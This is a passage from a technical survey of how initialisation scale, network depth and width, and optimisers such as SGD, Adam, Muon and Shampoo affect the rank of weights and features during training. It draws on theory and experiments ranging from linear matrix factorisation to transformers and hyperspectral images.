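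Varre and colleagues also prove that the final input-output map is the same for every $\gamma$, so the three networks in the table make identical predictions on every input even though their ranks differ by a factor of nearly 100. In this model at least, the rank of the hidden layer depends on how training started and carries no information about what the network learned.

Under gradient flow, rank stays put after a large initialisation. Varre and colleagues also construct a simple noisy training process in which the noise lowers the rank whatever the initial scale, so SGD with large, noisy steps may not preserve rank.

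### Two-layer ReLU networks

Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, compared large and small initialisation scales in a ReLU network with 5 inputs and 100 hidden units. They trained it by gradient descent with a very small penalty on the size of the weights and tracked the effective rank of the hidden weight matrix. The rank started at 5, the maximum, in both cases.

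With a large scale, the network fitted its training data after about 1,000 epochs, but the weight rank was still 5. The rank fell only at around 10 million epochs, which Boursier and colleagues attribute to the weight penalty acting slowly after the network had fitted the data. With a small scale, the rank fell within the first 1,000 epochs and stayed low. Someone who stopped both runs soon after the data were fitted would conclude that gradient descent lowers the rank only with the small scale.

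They also prove that, for data like those in the experiment, if the starting weights and the penalty are small enough, training ends with a network equivalent to a single hidden unit, with probability approaching 1 as the width grows. The weights of all the active units are then positive multiples of one vector, so their activations are proportional to one another and the feature rank is 1, as is the weight rank. A network with a hidden weight rank of 2 would have achieved a lower penalised loss on the same data, so the low rank comes from the path that training took from its small starting weights rather than from the penalty alone.

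However, starting from small weights does not guarantee low weight rank. Timor and colleagues analyse a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs, trained on two examples. The input vectors are between 90° and 180° apart, and the target vectors are linearly independent. The network can fit both examples perfectly with a rank-1 first layer, in which the two units' weight vectors point in opposite directions and each unit responds to one example. But whenever gradient flow from small weights reaches a perfect fit, the first layer has rank 2.

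Once a unit responds to only one example, the gradient can push it only along that example's input vector. The unit must also grow a lot, because no other unit produces the output for that example. Each unit therefore ends up leaning towards its own input, so two units cannot point in opposite directions if their inputs are less than 180° apart.

Timor and colleagues simulated this with starting vectors of length 0.0001 and 3 million steps of gradient descent per run. Of 288 runs, 79 reached a negligible loss, and none of those ended with weight matrices close to rank 1. The other 209 runs did not fit the data, so they are not relevant to the question.

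This counterexample concerns only the rank of the weights. The targets are independent, so any network that fits them, including the one with rank-1 weights, must have features of rank 2. Gradient flow does not reach the solution with the lowest weight rank, but no solution has a lower feature rank than the one it reaches.

### Deep ReLU networks

In deeper networks, theory again points to low rank. For two-class problems with the usual classification losses, gradient flow keeps enlarging the weights once every example is classified correctly. The direction of the weights approaches one that meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin, where the margin measures how clearly the outputs separate the classes for a given weight size. Timor and colleagues prove that if a sufficiently deep network reaches the true maximum, the stable rank of its weight matrices is about 2 or less in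 a suitable average, however wide the layers are. Gradient flow can meet the first-order conditions without reaching that maximum, so the result may not describe where training actually ends. Their result for squared error applies to the solution with the smallest weights, which weight decay encourages but plain gradient descent may not find.

Bantzis and colleagues prove a result about features as well as weights. They study how a deep ReLU network leaves the saddle at zero weights. From a tiny start, the direction of the whole weight vector settles long before its length changes much. The length then grows very quickly along that settled direction, called the escape direction, and the loss drops for the first time. For the fastest escape direction, at any layer $\ell > c^2$, the share of the squared singular values that lies outside the strongest direction is at most

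$$\frac{8c}{\sqrt{\ell}-c}, \qquad c = r\sqrt{2\ln r}$$

The same bound covers the layer's weight matrix and its features. The number $r$ measures the size of the data and of the initial gradient relative to the speed of escape. It is at least 1, and it doesn't increase as the network gets deeper.

So late layers approach rank 1, but the guarantee is very weak at ordinary depths. If $r$ is 2, $c$ is about 2.35, and the bound falls below 100% only after layer 449. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent finds the fastest direction. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that it does in wide networks, partly on the basis of a small experiment.

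Their MNIST run is better evidence for networks of normal size. After a six-layer network with small starting weights left the first saddle, one singular value dominated each layer's weight matrix, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second large singular value had appeared by the end of training. This fits the linear example above, where the rank falls and then rises as the network learns more directions. The behaviour of deep ReLU networks after the first saddle is still a matter of conjecture.

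Even the first escape isn't always of rank 1 in every layer. Bantzis and colleagues place eight points around a circle, with the gradient pushing neighbouring points in opposite directions. In a three-layer network, the fastest escape direction with rank-1 weights has speed 0.414, while one whose first layer has rank 2 has speed 0.5. Wider networks found the faster direction more often.

### Depth, width and scale in classifiers

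The examples so far relied on unequal gradient strengths, but with more than two layers, the rank can fall even if every direction has the same gradient strength. Suppose two directions start at 0.001 and 0.002, both with a gradient strength of 1. In a two-layer network, the stronger stays twice as large as the weaker, so the weaker is at 0.5 when the stronger reaches 1. In a three-layer network, the weaker is at 0.035 when the stronger reaches 1.

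Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, find this effect in a model of deep classifiers trained without weight decay. The model treats the features entering the last part of the network as free variables and applies $L$ linear layers to them. With $K$ classes, neural collapse corresponds to $K-1$ equal singular values in the logit matrix, the table of the network's outputs before they become probabilities. Small, unequal singular values move towards each other when $L=1$ and move apart when there are more layers.

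Initialisation scale matters because this instability is confined to small weights. For a special, highly structured starting point, and in rescaled units, Garrod and colleagues prove that neural collapse is unstable while the sum of the logit singular values is below

$$\frac{L-1}{L+1}(K-1)$$

and stable above it. For 16 classes the threshold is 5 with two layers and 9 with four. A network that starts well below the threshold spends its early training in the region where any inequality among the directions grows.

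They also explain why low-rank solutions are attractive at the end of training. Matrices that concentrate their strength in few directions lose less of it when multiplied together. For ten classes and $L=4$, a rank-2 solution with the classes evenly spaced around a circle produces outputs about 20 times as large as neural collapse does for the same total weight size. Once every example is classified correctly, larger outputs lower the classification loss.

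Width has the opposite effect. In a very wide network with random weights, the first gradient steps push all $K-1$ directions almost equally, so there is little initial inequality to amplify. Garrod and colleagues give this as a reason neural collapse is so common in practice, even though depth works against it.

They checked these predictions in ResNet-20 with a ReLU head of varying depth and width, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The rank of the class-average logits was close to 9 with the shallowest head, fell as the head got deeper, and generally rose with width. In these networks they did not vary the initialisation scale, which they list among the factors that could change the result. The logits of a linear head can also have lower rank than the features beneath them, so the experiment shows low-rank outputs but does not establish the rank of the earlier layers.

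### When only the change is low-rank

Practical networks often start with weights too large for the stages above to appear in the weight matrices themselves, but the stages can still appear in the difference between the trained and initial weights.

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, measured how the products of attention matrices, such as the query-key product, changed from their starting values. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and a GPT-2 language model on Wikipedia text, all with Adam. The stable rank of the change grew gradually during training and stayed low compared with that of the starting matrix. SGD produced a similar pattern.

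"Transformers learn through gradual rank increase" proves that ranks grow step by step in a simplified transformer whose attention matrices are diagonal and start very small. Training proceeds in stages whose length grows with the logarithm of one over the initialisation scale. In each stage the loss first stays flat, and then at most one new direction becomes active. The proof assumes gradient flow and a smooth activation function, so it covers neither ReLU nor Adam, and only experiments support the claim for ordinary transformers.

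A low-rank change added to a high-rank starting matrix leaves a high-rank matrix. Boix-Adserà and colleagues cite Yu and Wu's finding that the weights of transformers trained from the default scale are not low-rank, and note that it is compatible with their own results. According to the title of Yu and Wu's paper, the features of these models are low-rank even though the weights are not. If so, one can infer little about the features from a high weight rank, even if training changed the weights in only a few directions.

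*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) examines networks with far fewer outputs ($K$) than inputs ($d$). Most of the change in the first layer of such a network happens within a $2K$-dimensional subspace determined by the starting weights and the first gradient. In a test with 32 inputs and 4 classes, the other 24 singular values stayed close to their starting values when the activation function was smooth. They moved noticeably more with ReLU and similar functions.

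Their theorem covers a two-layer network with a frozen output layer and evenly varying inputs. In experiments on deeper networks, most of the change stayed inside such subspaces under gradient descent, SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon. These results suggest that the untouched directions act as a floor, as they do in the linear network of Varre and colleagues. If the floor is low, a few directions grow far above it and the weight rank falls. If it is high, the rank stays near its starting value even though only a few directions were trained.

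### How long does the starting scale matter?

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much the starting scale still affects a network after training, which they call initialisation memory. They trained ResNet-9, a small image network with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10 from 25 starting scales, between 0.1 and 2.5 times a reference value, with ten random seeds for each. Every optimiser started with a learning rate of 0.001 and ran for 300 epochs. They compared the highest and lowest average test accuracy across scales.

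With batches of 128 images, SGD fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every initial weight scale, but its test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Test accuracy varied across scales by 26.5 percentage points for SGD, 4.3 for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step) and 4.0 for Muon. With batches of 16, it varied by 22.8 points for SGD and 1.6 for Adam. The size of the final weights also depended on their initial size under SGD, while the other optimisers brought it to a common range.

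Das and colleagues explain this with three time scales, each of which adds up the effect of training steps in a different way. Here $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, $b$ the batch size and $\lambda$ the strength of an added penalty on the squared weights:

$$T_{\mathrm{SGD}} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2, \qquad T_{L_2} = \lambda\sum_k \eta_k, \qquad T_{\mathrm{adapt}} = \sum_k \eta_k$$

In the single-direction example, where $b$ is the second layer's strength, the optimisers differ in how they change $a^2-b^2$. Gradient flow preserves this difference exactly, which ties the trained weights to the starting ones. SGD's finite, noisy steps change it only at second order in the learning rate. The weight penalty shrinks it steadily. Adam's separate step sizes stop two terms from cancelling as they do under gradient flow, so the difference changes at first order in the learning rate.

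The table gives approximate values that ignore the gradual reduction of the learning rate during training. The runs lasted 300 epochs except where stated.

| Optimiser and setting | Time scale | Value | Spread in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001, batch 128 | $T_{\mathrm{SGD}}$ | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 epochs | $T_{\mathrm{SGD}}$ | 0.012 | about 26 |
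| SGD, learning rate 0.01, batch 16 | $T_{\mathrm{SGD}}$ | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, batch 128, $\lambda = 0.001$ | $T_{L_2}$ | 0.94 | 17.4 |
| The same with $\lambda = 0.005$ | $T_{L_2}$ | 4.7 | below 1 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001, batch 128 | $T_{\mathrm{adapt}}$ | about 94 | 4.3 |

More epochs at a tiny learning rate hardly help, because the relevant total grows with the square of the learning rate. Das and colleagues chose that setting as a diagnostic, and people don't normally train ResNets that way. With a standard SGD recipe (learning rate 0.1, momentum, weight decay and random image changes), the spread disappeared and test accuracy reached 94.2%. They derive the three formulas from small linear models and offer them, without proof, as an organising principle for ResNets.

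Das and colleagues measured accuracy and weight size but not rank, so any conclusion about rank from their results is an inference. Batch normalisation also complicates the comparison with the linear examples. Scaling up the weights of a normalised layer barely changes its output, but makes each gradient step turn the weights by a smaller angle. A large scale may therefore slow learning in these networks in a different way.

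If rank behaves as accuracy did, small-step SGD should leave a rank that depends on the starting scale, while Adam, Muon or well-regularised SGD should reach about the same rank, whether high or low, from any scale. A partial check by Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggests that Adam does not completely remove the effect of the starting scale. They multiplied the starting weights of a vision transformer by different factors and trained it on CIFAR-10 with Adam. After training, smaller starting weights still went with a lower stable rank of the change in the attention weights, in all three layers they report.

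## How can an optimiser change the rank?

Under gradient descent, the strongest directions of a weight matrix grow fastest, which lowers the rank. An optimiser can reduce or remove this difference in growth by changing the step size in each direction. Muon does this directly by taking a step of about the same size in every direction. Adam instead adjusts the step size for each weight, so its effect on the rank depends on the coordinates in which the weights are written.

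Most of the evidence comes from matrix factorisation, in which a linear network learns to reproduce a matrix. Unless stated otherwise, the ranks below are weight ranks, measured on the fitted matrix, which is the product of all the layers' weight matrices.

### One step of SGD, Muon and Adam

Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss for one weight matrix $W$. Its singular value decomposition is $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values and the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the principal directions. SGD subtracts a multiple of the gradient:

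$$W \leftarrow W - \eta G = W - U(\eta\Sigma)V^\top$$

A direction in which the gradient is 19 times as strong gets a step 19 times as large.

Muon keeps a running total $M$ of past gradients, called momentum, and discards its singular values:

$$M \leftarrow \beta M + G, \qquad M = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, UV^\top$$

An exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^\top$. It divides $M$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries and then usually applies this formula five times:

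$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^\top)X + 2.0315\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

The products don't change the principal directions, but they turn each singular value $x$ into $3.4445x - 4.7750x^3 + 2.0315x^5$. After five rounds, a singular value of 0.9 becomes 0.68 and one of 0.01 becomes 0.70. But one of 0.001 reaches only 0.47, and one of 0.0001 only 0.05. Muon's steps are therefore roughly equal only in directions with more than about a hundredth of the total strength.

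Adam keeps two running averages for every entry, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)G, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)G^2, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

The square, the root and the division all act entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, so at the first step $m$ equals $G$ and $\sqrt{v}$ equals $|G|$. Every weight therefore moves by almost exactly $\eta$, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient.

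What this does to the singular values depends on how the numbers happen to be arranged. Take two gradients:

$$G_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.34 & 0.07 \\ 1.34 & -0.07 \end{pmatrix}$$

$G_2$ is $G_1$ with its rows rotated by 45 degrees, and both have singular values 1.9 and 0.1. The singular values of the first step, leaving out the learning rate, are:

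| Optimiser | Step from $G_1$ | Step from $G_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1.9 and 0.1 | 1.9 and 0.1 |
| Muon (exact) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Adam | 2 and 0 | 1.41 and 1.41 |

For the gradient $G_1$, Adam's step drops the weak direction completely. For $G_2$, it makes the two directions equally strong, as Muon does. A single Adam step can therefore even out the gradient's directions or concentrate them, depending on the gradient.

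### Equal-rate growth

The previous section followed two directions of a two-layer linear network with target strengths 1 and 0.5, both starting at 0.001. Under gradient descent each grew in proportion to its size and to its remaining gradient. Under Muon, with small steps and no momentum, both layers grow at speed 1 along every direction that is still below its target. If $\sigma$ is the strength of the product along a direction, then

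$$\sqrt{\sigma(t)} = \sqrt{\sigma(0)} + t$$

until $\sigma$ reaches its target and stops. Neither the gradient strength nor the target appears in this formula, so the two directions stay exactly level until the weaker one is finished. The table compares the optimisers at the moments when the first direction has reached the same size, since their clocks are not comparable.

| First direction | Second, gradient descent | Participation ratio | Second, equal rates | Participation ratio |
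|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 1.02 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.030 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.049 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.193 | 1.08 | 0.50 | 1.48 |
| 1.00 (end) | 0.500 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 1.47 |

Both runs end at the same matrix because the targets set the final size of each direction. Gradient descent approaches the final rank from below, and equal-rate growth approaches it from above. Without targets, and with gradient strengths fixed at 1 and 0.5, both directions would reach size 1 together under equal-rate growth. Under gradient descent, the weaker direction would be at 0.03 when the stronger one reached 1.

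*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) states the general version as a proposition. When the strong and weak directions grow at the same rate, the weak one is completely fitted by the time the strong one is nearly fitted. This holds for any initialisation scale, whereas the scale matters a great deal under gradient descent.

### Directions that the data do not support

Equal rates also speed up shrinking. In *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026), Sabanayagam and Lucey work out how long a direction takes to appear, to settle at its target, and to vanish if its target is zero. They treat linear networks of any depth $L$. Gradient descent follows the growth law in the previous section, with a gradient strength of $\mu-\sigma$ for a direction of strength $\sigma$ and target $\mu$. Under Muon without momentum, the same direction follows

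$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = L\,\sigma^{1-1/L}\,\mathrm{sign}(\mu-\sigma)$$

Suppose the random starting weights of a two-layer network include a direction of strength 0.2 that the target matrix lacks. Muon reduces that strength to exactly zero by time 0.45. Gradient descent takes until time 498 to reduce it to 0.001 and until about 5,000 to reach 0.0001, and it never reaches zero. The time units depend on the learning rates, but the difference in the shape of the decay does not. Muon can therefore raise the weight rank early in training, when it learns weak directions that belong to the task, and lower it later, when it removes directions that don't. Sabanayagam and Lucey conclude that optimisers cannot be put in a single order from stronger to weaker low-rank bias.

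Their analysis of Adam uses a simplified version with no memory of past gradients. This version follows Muon's law while the gradient along a direction is much larger than $\epsilon$, and gradient descent's law, with time sped up, once the gradient is much smaller. In a two-layer network with a target of 1, the switch comes at a strength of about $\epsilon^2$. Their experiments use $\epsilon = 0.02$, which puts the switch at 0.0004. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the value in Singh's runs, the switch is at $10^{-16}$, so the gradient-descent regime has no practical effect.

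Adam and Muon follow the same law in this model only because the principal directions lie exactly along the coordinate axes. Each direction then corresponds to a single entry of the matrix, so rescaling entries is the same as rescaling singular values.

Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients. Without the constant it adds for stability, its first step would be exactly Muon's. In practice the constant dominates at first, so a new direction grows as it would under gradient descent. Once enough gradient history builds up, weak directions quickly catch up with strong ones, but that history also makes previously active directions harder to remove.

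Sabanayagam and Lucey trained networks of depth 2, 4 and 8 to reproduce a fully visible 16 by 16 matrix of rank 8. The stable rank and the entropy rank (computed from singular values) of the product of the weight matrices changed very differently during training under gradient descent, Adam, Muon and Shampoo, but ended at similar values because only one matrix fits the data.

More surprisingly, the final singular values were also nearly identical in a regression problem with 64 input dimensions and only 32 examples, so many matrices fit the data. But gradient descent and Muon could hardly differ on this problem. Neither changes the first layer along the 32 input directions that the examples do not cover, so the network's response to those directions is left over from its small starting weights. The data determine its response to the other 32 directions.

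### The rotation test

In matrix factorisation, the model is $W = UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ now stand for the two adjustable factors. If we rotate both factors by the same orthogonal matrix $Q$, nothing changes in the product:

$$(UQ)(VQ)^\top = UQQ^\top V^\top = UV^\top$$

The loss depends only on the product, so it is the same for every rotation. Singh asks whether the optimiser also treats the rotated and unrotated versions alike. Rotating the factors by $Q$ also rotates their gradients by $Q$. A gradient descent step is a multiple of the gradient, so the rotated run stays an exact rotated copy of the original, and both runs have the same product at every step. Singh calls such an optimiser rotation-equivariant.

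Unlike gradient descent, Adam can change the product $UV^\top$ by a different amount if the factors are rotated, even at the first step. Take factors with a single row, $U = V = (1, 0)$, and the loss $\frac{1}{2}w^2$, where $w = UV^\top = 1$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one Adam step brings $w$ down to 0.81. Rotating both factors by 45 degrees, to $(0.71, 0.71)$, leaves $w$ at 1, but one Adam step then brings it down to 0.74. Gradient descent with the same learning rate gives 0.81 in both cases.

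Singh proves that an optimiser that uses only the current gradient $G$ is equivariant exactly when its step has the form $H(GG^\top)\,G$ for some function $H$ of the Gram matrix. Such a step can rescale and mix the gradient's rows but cannot treat its columns differently.

A simpler test applies to optimisers whose step is the steepest descent direction under some norm, which measures the size of the step. Such an optimiser is equivariant if rotating a matrix never changes its norm. Gradient descent corresponds to the square root of the sum of squared entries and Muon to the largest singular value, and rotation changes neither. Adam corresponds to the largest absolute entry, and it fails the test because rotating the row $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees reduces its largest entry from 1 to 0.71.

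Singh also tested this over whole training runs, by randomly rotating the starting factors on twelve problems and training again on the same data. The rotations changed Adam's fitted matrix by 33% on average, but changed gradient descent's only by rounding error. Reordering the coordinates and flipping some signs moves the weights just as far, but it did not change Adam's fitted matrix, as the norm test predicts.

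Yet the rotations did not make Adam's solutions systematically better or worse. The average error was 0.544 before rotation and 0.537 after, a difference well within the variation between problems. The starting weights are random with no preferred direction, so no coordinate system can be better on average. Basis dependence alone therefore does not explain why Adam finds high-rank solutions.

### Nine optimisers on matrix sensing

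In matrix sensing, the learner has to reconstruct a hidden matrix from a few random weighted sums of its entries. Singh used 40 by 40 matrices of rank 3, with 462 measurements for 1,600 unknown entries. The model was a product of two 40 by 40 matrices, so it could represent a matrix of any rank. The weights started at a typical size of 0.001, and training used no weight decay. Every run fitted the measurements almost perfectly, so the optimiser alone determined which of the many fitting matrices the model learned.

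The recovery error is the distance between the fitted matrix and the hidden matrix, divided by the hidden matrix's size. The rank is the entropy rank computed from the fitted matrix's singular values.

| Optimiser | Rotation-equivariant | Recovery error | Entropy rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
| Scalar-Adam | yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
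| Lion | no | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Signum | no | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | no | 0.573 | 14.37 |

Scalar-Adam is Adam with one step size shared by all entries of both factors. Lion and signum use only the signs of averaged gradients, and RMSProp and Adafactor are closely related to Adam. The two groups are clearly separated in both recovery error and rank. The values are averages over three random seeds. Singh chose each learning rate to give the lowest recovery error, and this choice requires knowing the hidden matrix.

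Muon's first place is surprising because equal-rate growth removes the head start that produces low rank. The learning rate explains much of this discrepancy. Muon recovered the matrix almost exactly at rates of 0.03 and 0.1, but its error was 0.748 at 0.01 and 0.915 at 0.003. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of rates. Singh notes that equal-rate growth predicts Muon's poor results at small rates, though the five-round approximation may also contribute when singular values are small. Muon fitted the measurements in the fewest steps at 0.003, so choosing the rate by fitting speed would have led to the error of 0.915.

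Muon's low rank in this experiment thus seems to come from large steps followed by a slow reduction of the learning rate. Signum behaved similarly, even though it fails the rotation test. At a learning rate of 0.003, its error was 0.445 after 20,000 steps, 0.054 when Singh stretched the schedule to 40,000, and 0.000 at 60,000. At a rate of 0.001, the error stayed at 0.65 or above however long the schedule was. So an optimiser that depends on the basis can also find the low-rank answer, given enough steps and a suitable learning rate.

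The separation persisted at larger sizes for most of the methods. With matrices from 64 by 64 to 256 by 256 and ten seeds each, Muon's error was always 0.000, while gradient descent's rose from 0.143 to 0.410 and Adam's from 0.574 to 0.741. Shampoo, whose damping constant was not tuned, did worse than Adam at four of the five sizes.

The starting scale affected the optimisers as the two-direction model predicts. When Singh started from weights ten times as large, gradient descent's error rose from 0.131 to 0.318 and scalar-Adam's from 0.201 to 0.358. Muon's stayed at 0.000, and Adam's barely changed.

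### Sharing Adam's second moment

Adam's separate step sizes do two things. They give weak coordinates relatively large steps, and they tie the result to the basis. To see how much of the rank comes from the separate step sizes, Singh built a family of optimisers between Adam and scalar-Adam. The denominator is

$$(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)^{p}\,(\bar{s}+\epsilon)^{1-p}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the root of the average of $v$ over all entries of both factors. Setting $p=1$ gives Adam and $p=0$ gives scalar-Adam. As $p$ went from 1 to 0 in five steps, with the best learning rate at each, the recovery error fell from 0.570 through 0.459, 0.348 and 0.260 to 0.201. The entropy rank of the fitted matrix fell from 14.5 to 5.4. On 128 by 128 matrices it fell from 36.6 to 12.0.

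Scalar-Adam's low rank can be explained by how it scales the gradient. Dividing every entry by the same number changes how fast the weights move but not their direction. Singh proves that, in the limit of small steps, such an optimiser follows the same path as gradient descent at a different speed. The theorem doesn't strictly cover scalar-Adam, which divides by a number that depends on past gradients, but the experiments agree with it.

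A third variant, with one step size per row, passes the rotation test but still treats rows differently. Its entropy rank was 9.0 and its recovery error was 0.461, so it closed about 60% of the gap in rank between Adam and scalar-Adam but only about 30% of the gap in error.

Passing the rotation test also does not guarantee a low-rank answer. Singh tried an equivariant method that multiplies each factor's gradient by the inverse of the other factor's Gram matrix, plus a damping constant. This evens out the growth rates of strong and weak directions, and the fitted matrix had an entropy rank of 13.7 and an error of 0.609, slightly worse than Adam's. The test checks whether an optimiser's answer depends on the basis, but the answer's rank depends on how fast weak directions grow relative to strong ones.

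The price of the lower rank is speed. Scalar-Adam needed about eight times as many steps as Adam to fit the measurements.

### When the target is only roughly low-rank

Real matrices rarely have an exact rank of 3. Singh therefore mixed the rank-3 signal with a component spread over all the remaining directions, and varied the share of the total energy (the sum of squared entries) that this tail held. These are the recovery errors:

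| Energy in the tail | Gradient descent | Muon | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.112 | 0.000 | 0.542 |
| 1% | 0.214 | 0.191 | 0.555 |
| 4% | 0.351 | 0.354 | 0.597 |
| 12% | 0.549 | 0.580 | 0.685 |
| 25% | 0.727 | 0.752 | 0.776 |

Muon's lead over gradient descent disappears once about 4% of the energy lies outside the three main directions. At 25%, all three methods perform fairly similarly and none recovers the matrix well.

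Singh also tested hyperspectral images, which record a hundred or more wavelengths for every pixel. Each image forms a matrix with one row per pixel and one column per wavelength. The task was to predict the missing entries from a random subset by fitting a product of two factors, which limits the rank to 48. Singh compared optimisers at equal training loss on four images, each at two sampling densities.

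With the sparser sampling of Indian Pines, an image of farmland, the fitted matrix had an entropy rank of 13.6 under gradient descent, 27.7 under Adam and 36 under Muon. The error on the missing entries rose in the same order, from 0.0151 to 0.0263 to 0.0339. Each learning rate was chosen by training loss alone.

Most of the difference between Adam and gradient descent disappeared when the learning rate was chosen to minimise the error on the missing entries. Adam's rank was only 0.15 to 0.63 higher than gradient descent's on Indian Pines and on Pavia University, a second image. Neither method still had a consistent advantage in error. In the four comparisons, Adam's error was clearly lower once, by 3.1%, gradient descent's was clearly lower once, by 7.6%, and the other two were too close to call.

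The learning rate mattered even more for Muon. On Pavia University, with the rank limit raised to 96, a learning rate of 0.03 gave an entropy rank of 93.6, and 0.1 gave 9.8. The lower-rank solution predicted the missing entries about twelve times as accurately. Two experiments that each tried a different one of these rates would have supported opposite conclusions about whether Muon preserves rank.

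Adam still depended on the basis at small learning rates. At a rate of 0.000001, scalar-Adam's fitted matrices were within 0.06% of gradient descent's on all four images, while Adam's differed by 5% to 18%. Making Adam's steps even smaller did not close the gap. Adam's rank was higher on three images, by up to 7.6, but lower on the fourth, Botswana, by 1.2 to 2.3.

### The same symmetry in attention

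In a transformer's attention layer, only the product of the query and key matrices affects how much tokens attend to one another, so the rotation argument applies to each attention head. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair started with rotated versions of the same query and key matrices, so they computed the same function. Under Adam, their outputs differed after one step by about ten thousand times what rounding error would explain, and their query-key products ended 56% apart. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, the models in each pair did not diverge.

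The starting matrices had full rank, so Singh measured the entropy rank of the change in the query-key product. After 1,500 steps, it was 12.3 for SGD, 14.2 for scalar-Adam, 17.1 for Adam and 17.8 for Muon, but Adam and Muon had not yet fitted the data as well as the others. When Singh compared all four at the same training loss, Adam's rank was 17.3 and Muon's was 14.3, about level with scalar-Adam, so the ranks no longer followed the order that the growth rates predict.

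Muon's drop fits the idea that it brings in many directions early and removes unneeded ones later, but one small task is weak evidence. Validation accuracy was about 40% for all four optimisers, so the difference in weight rank had no visible effect on generalisation. Singh did not measure feature rank, so these results don't show how the optimisers affect it.

### When does a spectral step lower the loss more?

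Equal-sized steps may be useful for reasons unrelated to the rank they produce. Davis and Drusvyatskiy compare one Euclidean step (plain gradient descent) with one spectral step (Muon without momentum) on a single weight matrix. Let $A$ be the matrix of features entering the layer, from $n$ inputs. If $W$ changes by $\Delta$, the layer's outputs change by $\Delta A$, and a safe step must keep this change small. Two bounds are available:

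$$\|\Delta A\|_F^2 \le \|A\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2\,\|\Delta\|_F^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\Delta A\|_F^2 \le \|A\|_F^2\,\|\Delta\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values and $\|\cdot\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest singular value. Gradient descent is the best step under the first bound and the spectral step is the best under the second. For a squared-error loss, the guaranteed reductions are

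$$\frac{n}{2}\,\frac{\|G\|_F^2}{\|A\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n}{2}\,\frac{\|G\|_*^2}{\|A\|_F^2}$$

where $\|G\|_*$ is the sum of the gradient's singular values. Dividing the second by the first shows that the spectral step has the better guarantee when

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i(G)\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i(G)^2} \;\ge\; \mathrm{srank}(A)$$

The left side, which they call the nuclear rank, is the participation ratio formula applied to the gradient's singular values instead of variances. The right side is the uncentred stable rank of the incoming features. If the left side is at least twice the right, the spectral step not only has a better guarantee but is certain to reach a loss at least as low.

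For an untrained ReLU layer, the stable rank on the right is at most about 3.14. A gradient with one singular value of 10 and nine of 1 has a nuclear rank of 3.3, so a spectral step has a slightly better guarantee than a Euclidean one. If the largest singular value were 100, the nuclear rank would be 1.2 and the Euclidean step would have the better guarantee.

In simplified regression models with random features, Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that the gradient's nuclear rank soon grows in proportion to the data dimension and stays high for a substantial part of training. In NanoGPT, they find that the gradient's nuclear rank could be large in the feed-forward layers, while the stable rank of the activations stayed far below its maximum of 3,072.

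In this condition, low feature rank is a cause, because features with one dominant direction force gradient descent to take small steps in every direction. The condition does not imply that Muon will raise the rank, and in the NanoGPT run the activations' stable rank stayed low even with Muon.

### Do the challenges to Muon bear on rank?

Muon's advantage on matrix factorisation is disputed. In a systematically tuned comparison on low-rank problems, Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026, *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*) report that Muon does not consistently outperform AdamW, and that several previously reported advantages depend on the hyperparameters.

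This fits Singh's results better than the nine-optimiser table suggests, because Muon, the best method in that table, did worse than the table's worst method when the learning rate changed. AdamW also includes weight decay, which tends to reduce rank and which Singh deliberately left out.

When the hidden matrix has an exact rank of 3, recovering it means finding a matrix of rank 3, so equal recovery errors near zero imply nearly equal ranks. On real data, similar errors are weaker evidence of similar ranks. With well-chosen learning rates, Adam and gradient descent predicted the missing entries of the hyperspectral images about equally well, but Adam's rank was slightly higher in all four comparisons.

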